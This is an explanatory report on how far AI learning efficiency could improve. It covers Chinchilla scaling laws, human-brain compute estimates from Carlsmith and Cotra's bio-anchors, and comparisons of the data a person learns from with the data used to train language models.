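# Upper bounds on learning efficiency from the human brain and ideal learners

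## What learning efficiency is and what would count as a limit on it

Learning efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of computation or data. The term applies to a child learning a language as well as to a computer program that adjusts billions of numbers to predict text. It has improved quickly in artificial intelligence, where each year developers can train a system to a given level of ability with several times less computation than the year before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, guesses that the computation needed falls by a factor of about ten a year, with a range from 2 to 50. That figure reflects better training methods and better data, which people in the field together call software, and excludes gains from faster chips.

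If software alone keeps improving, how far can it go?

Gains from using hardware more fully have a simple limit. A training program that runs a chip at 40 percent of its maximum operations per second can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from using the chip more fully, because use cannot exceed 100 percent. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt at OpenAI to measure progress in software, excludes this factor by counting operations. Entrants in a public contest had cut the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, but that drop reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware as well as better methods. The paper found a tenfold reduction in the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy.

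Counting the operations in a training run doesn't show what fraction of the possible efficiency the run reached. A limit therefore has to come from an argument, and the arguments differ a great deal in what they establish.

### The quantities

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are word fragments. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate.

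Training compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with an exact count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it at most about 10 percent off. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

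Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit). An average loss of 2.58 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens, and this number of tokens is called the perplexity.

Compute efficiency is how little training compute a learner needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and sample efficiency is how little data it needs. The two can change by different amounts, and even in opposite directions. Hernandez and Brown measured the training compute that successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the neural-network boom in 2012. GoogLeNet, a later design, needed 11 times fewer passes over the training pictures, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations,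 so the saving in compute was only 4.3-fold. ShuffleNet, which came later still, needed more passes than GoogLeNet but far fewer operations for each, so it matched AlexNet with 21 times less compute. (Passes over the same pictures measure how many examples the network sees, which is not quite the number of different examples it needs.) By 2019 the total saving in compute was 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold saving if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy.

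Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since some reference date, so it combines hardware and software in one number. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that the reference methods needed, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. This is the number of operations the old method would need to match the new system if it were scaled up but not otherwise improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) splits effective compute into effective parameters and effective data. In this account, better software makes a model behave as though it were larger and had been trained on more text, and the two gains multiply because compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data.

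### A formula for loss

How loss depends on size and data is something researchers measure by training many models and fitting a curve. The best-known curve is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 models, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they went on to train with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The constant E is the irreducible loss, the part that no increase in parameters or tokens removes. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model: even after perfect training, N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, since the model sees a limited sample of text and takes a limited number of steps.

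Under this law, a method can use less data but more compute. The model above, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, has a size penalty of 0.354 and a data penalty of 0.536, for a loss of 2.58. If the model is ten times larger, the size penalty falls to 0.162, so the data penalty can rise to 0.728, which corresponds to about 6.7 billion tokens, before the loss returns to 2.58. The larger model reaches the same loss with a third of the text, but it uses 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^20, about 3.3 times as much. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether data or compute is scarce. A limit on data efficiency is therefore not automatically a limit on compute efficiency, or vice versa.

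These constants describe one family of models, with one architecture, trained on one body of text using the methods of 2022, and they contained errors even for those models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the curve again, and got noticeably different numbers. Part of the difference came from rounding. Writing the data exponent as 0.28 when the fit gave 0.2849 shifts the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed.

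| Constant | What it governs | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss that never goes away | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | size penalty | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | how fast more parameters reduce it | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | data penalty | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | how fast more tokens reduce it | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The constant B changes fivefold in the refit, and its new standard error is more than half its value. But the worked example hardly changes. With the new constants, the larger model needs 6.0 billion tokens and three times the compute. The practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of compute also matches the new constants better than the old ones, which implied about 70. The curve is less reliable far beyond the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get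 worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form that mostly extrapolates with less error.

So the law is a good summary of how one training recipe behaves, but it is not a law of learning in general. Hoffmann and colleagues urge that future methods raise the exponents, which implies that the exponents depend on the method.

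### Floors and ceilings

Headroom is the factor by which efficiency could still improve before reaching a limit. It is usually expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. There are two very different ways to learn about its size.

One way to show that there is headroom is to point to a system that already learns more efficiently. Suppose an AI system needs 10^28 FLOP of training to do the work of a human expert, and a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP on the way to adulthood. If both figures are right and the comparison is fair, the brain learns the same work with 10,000 times less computation, so the headroom is at least 4 orders of magnitude. This is an existence proof, so it requires only one example and no theory of learning.

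An upper bound on headroom, such as the claim that it is at most 4 OOMs, is a statement about all learners of some kind, including methods that nobody has thought of. Only a theorem or a physical law can establish one. An existence proof cannot, because it shows only that some level of efficiency is possible. Similarly, a four-minute mile doesn't show that a three-and-a-half-minute mile is impossible. Showing that would take a fact about muscles and oxygen that holds for every runner. Long failure to find a better method is some evidence that none exists, but it is weak evidence in a field where the methods improve every year.

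Comparison with the human brain therefore gives a minimum for how much AI learning efficiency could improve, not a maximum. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the comparison this way. Assuming somewhat larger training runs, it suggests "at least 5 more OOMs" (orders of magnitude), then argues that the brain is not the limit. Treating the brain as the limit would require separate evidence that evolution came close to the best possible learner.

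The floor is also uncertain. If the figure for the brain is too low by a factor of 100, the floor drops by 2 OOMs. If part of what an adult knows came from the genes, the lifetime count leaves out some of what it took to learn it. And the brain proves that matter can learn this efficiently, but not that a program on current chips can. These doubts can all lower the floor, but none of them sets an upper limit on learning efficiency.

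The same note by Forethought includes a physical limit on the energy efficiency of hardware, but learning efficiency has no limit as clearly defined. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which by the note's estimate allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures for each low-precision operation, a chip could reach 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 OOMs above the roughly 10^13 that present chips achieve. The ten erasures are an estimate, but the principle applies to every machine that erases bits.

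### Downwards and upwards

Room for improvement in learning efficiency can be measured in two ways. Downward headroom is how much less compute could produce the same ability. Upward headroom is how much more ability the same compute could produce, which researchers express as the extra compute the old method would have needed to reach that ability. The two numbers often differ, because they are equal only if the old and new methods' curves are parallel on a chart of ability against compute.

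DeepMind's models show that the measured gain from an improvement in method depends on whether the comparison is made at the old model's performance or the new one's. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted law gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. With parameters and data in the best proportion, a model of about 47 billion parameters could match Gopher with half the compute, a gain of 2. Ho and colleagues calculate a two- to fourfold saving from switching to Chinchilla's proportions. But a developer who kept to the usual practice of the time, about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size, would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla, which makes the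 gain nearly 7.

The upward figure is also far more sensitive to small changes. With the original constants, before rounding, the downward gain is 3 and the upward gain is several hundred. Training on only 300 billion tokens imposes a minimum loss that adding parameters cannot lower. Near that minimum, a tiny change in the target loss causes an enormous change in the compute needed to reach it.

The efficiency gain from a new method can also grow with the compute budget. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. In extreme cases, the old method may barely be able to match the new one's performance at all. Hernandez and Brown suspect that DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, might have needed 1,000 times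 more compute or beyond to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that later mastered the board game Go. They warn that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers without much meaning.

There is a limit to how far the compute needed to train a capable model can fall, if only because the learner must process enough data to find out what the world is like. For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) interprets its estimate of the room above human learning as upward headroom. A footnote adds that downward headroom could be much smaller, since nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). An estimate of 10 orders of magnitude upwards may therefore be consistent with 3 or 4 downwards. Downward headroom affects how little compute a latecomer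 would need to copy an existing ability, while upward headroom affects how far the best-equipped developer could go.

### Three tests for a bound

Anyone who proposes a limit on learning should say whether it limits the right quantity, which learners it covers, and whether someone proved, measured or guessed it.

Many true limits don't bound learning efficiency because they apply to a different quantity. Landauer's principle limits the energy per operation but not the number of operations learning takes. Loss is a subtler case. Scaling laws predict loss, so people look for its minimum, but it is only a proxy for ability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes the model after the first stage of training, on raw text. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to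 solve science problems and write code. In practice, much of the improvement in ability does not show up in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models that had equal perplexity before that later training. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose over time, at about half the speed of the best open-weight models. If ability can improve while loss stays the same, a limit on loss does not limit ability.

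The class of learners matters because a theorem applies only to learners that meet its conditions. For example, any program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, but this limit doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers by their digits, which never compares two items. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a limit of this type for their own law. It is a classical result that, for methods that adjust a model step by step from samples of data, the data penalty can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. Their measured exponent of 0.28 is well below 0.5. Even if the result fully applies, it covers only learners that work this way, and it restricts the exponent but not the constant B, so we can't infer from it alone how many tokens a learner needs to reach a given loss.

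Published numbers range from those derived from physics to guesses, but they look alike when written as powers of ten. The constant E is a measurement, and the refit moved it from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift of about four standard errors. Forethought's estimate of how far learning could improve beyond the human level is instead a product of factors for better data, freedom from biological constraints and several other things, each with a range such as 3 to 100. Forethought says this involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and calls the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

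## How much computation a human brain performs while growing up

The usual figure for the computation behind an adult mind is 10^24 FLOP. By a common estimate, a computer would need about 10^15 FLOP per second to do what a human brain does, and 30 years contain about 10^9 seconds. Stopping at age 18 would give 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the choice of age hardly matters, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the estimate of FLOP per second. A computer that worked ten times faster than the brain would finish in three years but perform the same number of operations.

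Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. That amount may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when advanced AI would arrive.

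### Counting the signals between neurons

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Each spike slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which fires its own spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

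Carlsmith assumes that a typical synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, while many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100. His range is lower mainly because spikes take energy. One calculation he cites found that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying his range by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second.

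The simplest model needs one FLOP each time a spike arrives at a synapse, an addition that changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP. This covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else the simple model omits. The total for synapses is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

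A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but this can still take substantial computation if the simulation has to update every neuron at every time step, even when no spike has arrived. Simple units like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would need about 10^13 FLOP per second for the whole brain. A popular simplified model of a spiking neuron takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

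The low end of the range, 10^13, assumes that the synapse count is at the low end of estimates, that spikes are rare, and that one addition per spike and very simple neuron models are enough. The high end, 10^17, assumes that there are ten times as many synapses, that each receives a spike every second, and that both synapses and neurons need detailed models.

The rate has to include learning, because a brain adjusts its synapses as it works. Without learning, the lifetime total would measure the computation needed to run a trained brain for 30 years rather than to train one. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain follows. Three of Carlsmith's experts favoured the view that learning takes about as much computation as gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains artificial networks, which would roughly double the computation required. He judges that learning probably fits within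 his range, but he also names it as one of the more likely reasons that a figure in the upper half would be needed.

### A much higher count

The best-known argument for a higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a network seven layers deep. Carlsmith estimates that running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, 20,000 times the top of his main range. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

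This result doesn't show that the brain's work requires so much arithmetic. The network had to match the cell's voltage and individual spikes to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on that precision. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought that a smaller network could probably match the cell. And some systems, such as hurricanes, take a lot of computation to predict but can't compute much themselves. The researchers proposed a good test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits.

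The structure of neurons also gives reason to doubt that single neurons are so powerful. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can transform signals before they reach the cell body. Suppose that 1,000 inputs are added up and passed through one threshold function. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the threshold, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each apply a threshold to their own 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, they can't contain more thresholds than inputs, so the computation can grow at most about elevenfold. But this limit applies to the computation in each time step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. If a simulation had to update hundreds of branches every millisecond, it could exceed that estimate a hundredfold or more.

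### Vision, energy and communication

Another approach is to estimate the computation done by a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated it as a detector of edges and motion with about a million output fibres. At 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per fibre per second, the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

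The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Recent neural networks that predict the actual spikes of retinal cells need far more computation than he estimated, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. Estimates for the same tissue therefore differ by four or five orders of magnitude, largely because Moravec wanted only the useful result of retinal processing, while the networks reproduce the retina's own signals. The useful result is the relevant one for a comparison with AI, because an AI doesn't have to send its signals in the retina's format. This favours the lower figure, although that figure leaves out some of what the retina does.

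Carlsmith made a similar estimate from image recognition. An efficient image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP per second. His middle case assumes that human-level recognition takes 100 times more computation and uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. This agrees well with the estimate from counting spikes, but the agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up".

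The brain's energy use gives something closer to an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle is enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases, a computer would need at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The principle alone doesn't guarantee this, since some computations that take many FLOP on an ordinary computer can in theory erase almost nothing. The more persuasive argument is that the brain's parts use energy inefficiently. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, and if each useful operation takes at least one molecule, the limit falls to roughly 10^20 FLOP per second. The estimate from imitating single neurons is ten times higher, which suggests that much of the arithmetic it counts is overhead from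 the imitation.

The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, estimated that the brain moves less data per second than a V100, a graphics chip that performs 10^14 FLOP per second. If the balance between moving data and computing is similar in brains and chips, the brain needs 10^14 FLOP per second or less. AI Impacts, a research group, treated spikes as steps through a network and applied the ratio of such steps to FLOP in eight supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith checked neither estimate. They differ by at least two orders of magnitude, which suggests that the method can't yet narrow the range.

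| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP over 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes, simple and detailed models | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Imitating each neuron with a deep network | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Retina, edges and motion only | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
| Retina, predicting its spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
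| Energy, one ATP molecule per FLOP | at most 10^20 | at most 10^29 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 | at most 10^23 |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for the task, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it requires more than 10^21. These are his personal probabilities, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. He finds the arguments for a requirement below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than those for one above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer may not have to model each one.

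The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is therefore the middle of a range from 10^22 to 10^26, with a small chance that the true figure is as high as 10^30. Some of the inputs, such as the number of neurons, are measured. But the number of FLOP per spike is a modelling choice, and it alone accounts for two of the range's four orders of magnitude.

### Cotra's thousandfold penalty

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" for training a general intelligence with a certain amount of computation. Her six ways of measuring that amount included the evolution anchor, which is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, and the lifetime anchor, which is the computation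 one brain performs on the way to adulthood.

Cotra multiplied the 10^24 FLOP estimate by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for machines being less efficient learners than brains, which gives 10^27. After she ruled out very small training runs, her median for 2020 came to about 10^28. She applied the penalty partly because artificial networks needed much more data than people do, and partly because machines tend to be worse than their biological counterparts. In comparisons of energy use, the gap was 1 to 3 orders of magnitude by one measure and 3 to 5 by another.

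Even with the penalty, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. She reasoned that if a brain's lifetime of computation were enough, someone could have trained transformative AI already. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like algorithms, objected in 2021 that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however cheap it would be. He also argued that the penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is already in FLOP, so it already includes the cost of doing a brain's work on a computer. Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. At the chip efficiency he assumed, 10^15 FLOP per second would draw 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times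 more than the brain's 20 watts. Adding a further factor of 1,000 because machines are generally worse than organisms would raise this to 200 megawatts for no reason. (His chip is too inefficient. A V100 draws 300 watts for 10^14 FLOP per second, so ten of them would need 3 kilowatts. But the logic doesn't depend on the figure.)

Byrnes thinks the right factor is well below 1, because a program can do what neurons do without simulating them. For example, some circuits of neurons exist to produce a steady rhythm. A simulation would track perhaps 30 cells and all their connections, but a programmer could get the same rhythm from a single line of code that computes a sine wave.

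Byrnes's case depends on four assumptions: human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, this algorithm is very different from today's deep networks, people could understand it, and they will eventually find it. One reader replied that the whole argument depends on these assumptions and that Byrnes had given no reason to believe them. Byrnes agreed that he was only working out what follows if they are true. Cotra's report had largely rejected them.

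The double-counting objection is correct about energy but not about data. Carlsmith's figure estimates the computation needed to run the brain's own algorithm on a computer, with no allowance for a worse algorithm. A learner that needs 1,000 times more experience will perform about 1,000 times more operations, even if each operation uses no more energy. Cotra was forecasting what people would build, whereas Byrnes was asking how much computation the brain's method would take if people had it. Cotra's penalty is therefore, in effect, a guess that when AI reached the human level, it would still have room to become about 3 orders of magnitude more efficient.

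Her report also limited how much of the gap better software could close. It assumed that the compute requirement under the lifetime anchor would halve every 3.5 years and fall by only 2 orders of magnitude in total, to about 10^26 by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, identifies the assumption of slow software progress as the main error and estimates that efficiency actually improved about threefold a year. At that pace, a gain of 2 orders of magnitude takes a little over four years. Gains on language models may not carry over fully to transformative AI, but they don't support a limit of 2 orders of magnitude.

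### From possible to findable

The argument from the brain to better AI has four premises:

1. The brain's abilities come from computation.
2. Some known number of FLOP is enough to do that computation.
3. A real computer could run an equivalent algorithm at about that cost.
4. People could find such an algorithm.

It is widely, though not universally, accepted that the brain computes. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a program can do. The argument here requires only that a computer can give equally good outputs for the same inputs, so it can be sound whether or not the computer would be conscious.

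Expressing the brain's work in FLOP is harder, because there is no single correct way to convert it. Carlsmith points out that ordinary chips raise the same problem. A V100 performs 10^14 FLOP per second, but simulating every transistor in it would take far more. Counting low-level events in the brain could likewise overstate its computing power. For an existence proof, such an overestimate is harmless, since it makes the brain look less efficient than it is and the headroom smaller.

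It is more doubtful that a real computer could run the algorithm with that amount of computation. Carlsmith assumes that memory and data transfer never slow the computer down. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, or the memory of about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, although ten of those chips could do the arithmetic. He also counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, at least 1,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, and he may well be right, but until someone solves it, actual hardware may be unable to match the brain's figure.

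None of this shows that people can find the algorithm. To fill this gap, *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, explicitly assumes that computation is the main bottleneck and that AI developers will not be much less efficient than nature at turning computation into intelligence. If both hold, human-level AI should arrive by the time developers have as much computation as nature used. But a sceptic would mostly dispute the second assumption, and the brain's existence doesn't support it.

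Copying the brain directly looks difficult. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power was not the main obstacle. Carlsmith also cites a study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor whose design is fully known. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

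People keep finding efficient algorithms without copying the brain, which is the better evidence that they can find them. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has improved since 2020 through more computation and steady gains in efficiency, without the change of paradigm that some of Cotra's critics expected. That record makes further gains likely, but it can't show that the same methods will reach the brain's efficiency. Byrnes allows that the brain's learning algorithm may be too intricate for people to work out, in which case only an automated search could find something like it. That search would require additional computation, because the 10^24 FLOP covers only running the learning algorithm once.

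## How much data a person learns from

One reason for Cotra's thousandfold penalty was that artificial networks need more data than people do. How much more depends on what counts as a person's data. A large language model learns from tens of thousands to millions of times more words than a person hears and reads. But if raw signals from the eyes count, a four-year-old may already have received as much data as the model.

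### Words heard and read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18. Patel's own estimate is about 200 million tokens. He estimates that the most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

His rate is about twice what researchers have measured for speech. For *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, Brushe, Lynch and colleagues (2020) had infants wear a recorder for 16 hours while software counted the words adults spoke within about ten feet. At six months the average was 1,052 words an hour, almost the same as the 1,041 in an earlier American study. At that rate a child would hear about 110 million words by age 18. But families differ by much more than a factor of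 two, with daily counts ranging from 2,958 to 45,849 words.

Reading makes up some of the difference. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up hearing little speech and reading nothing has heard about 30 million words. For someone who reads two or three books a week, the total could be 400 million. Patel's estimate lies between the two.

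Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A token is about three-quarters of a word, so this is about 11 trillion words, or 28,000 times as many as Frank's keen reader has encountered and 375,000 times as many as his 20-year-old with the least exposure to language. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the ratios are about 190,000 and 2.5 million. The gap is therefore about 4.5 to 6.4 orders of magnitude, and Patel's "close to a million fold" is towards the top of that range.

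### What the senses deliver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, thinks that a count of words leaves out most of the data a child learns from. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes by sight, based on 16,000 waking hours and an optic nerve that carries about 1 megabyte per second. LeCun estimates that a large language model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he was still making this argument in 2026.

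The estimate depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerve. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out another version of the calculation, in which each of 2 million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes per second. The child then receives 10^15 bytes, 50 times as much data as the biggest models are trained on.

It also matters where along the path from eye to brain one measures, because the visual system discards or compresses most of the signal. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits per second, but that the optic nerve behind them carries 100 megabits at most. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity, gives only 1 megabit for the signal leaving the retina and 10 kilobits for the part that reaches the main input layer of the visual cortex. Multiplying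 each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours gives very different totals:

| Where the signal is measured | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^10 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Leaving the colour-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 10^16 |
| Optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 10^8 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Optic nerve (LeCun) | 8 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^13 |
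| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 |

Estimates in tokens disagree just as much. Patel puts all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but doesn't show how he calculated this. Ten to a hundred billion tokens would be about 25 to 250 per waking second, and roughly 100 to 10,000 times less data than the 10 to 100 trillion tokens used to train a model. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, estimates about 32,000 trillion tokens by age 30. One commenter objected that most of this visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve.

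A byte of vision is also a poor equivalent to a byte of text, because what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before, whereas a page of text rarely repeats the previous page. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards this as an advantage, since a learner can only practise predicting one part of its input from another if the parts are related. He may be right that redundant data is useful, but a child learns almost nothing from a second hour of looking at the same bedroom wall, even though that hour adds as many bytes as the first.

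### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure how much information people use. They counted the different outcomes a person could produce in a given time and expressed this in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. They included only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key changes the text and adds information, but pressing the same key harder does not.

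An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers don't seem to explain this rate, because people memorise information at similar speeds. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. Champions at memorising a shuffled deck of cards and strings of 0s and 1s managed about 18 and 5 bits per second, respectively. Rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at roughly 30 to 50, so 10 bits per second is a typical value rather than a strict maximum.

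At 10 bits per second, a person uses about 3.8 × 10^9 bits in the waking hours of 18 years, or less than 500 megabytes. If each word has five characters and each character carries 1 bit, Llama 3's training text contains about 5.6 × 10^13 bits, roughly 15,000 times as many. This gap is about as large as the one for words, as expected, since ordinary speech delivers about 13 bits per second at the same 5 bits per word.

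One objection to the argument is that the tasks leave out most of what the body does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The true figure must be lower, because joints move smoothly and together, while the calculation treats each one as free to take any position at any moment.

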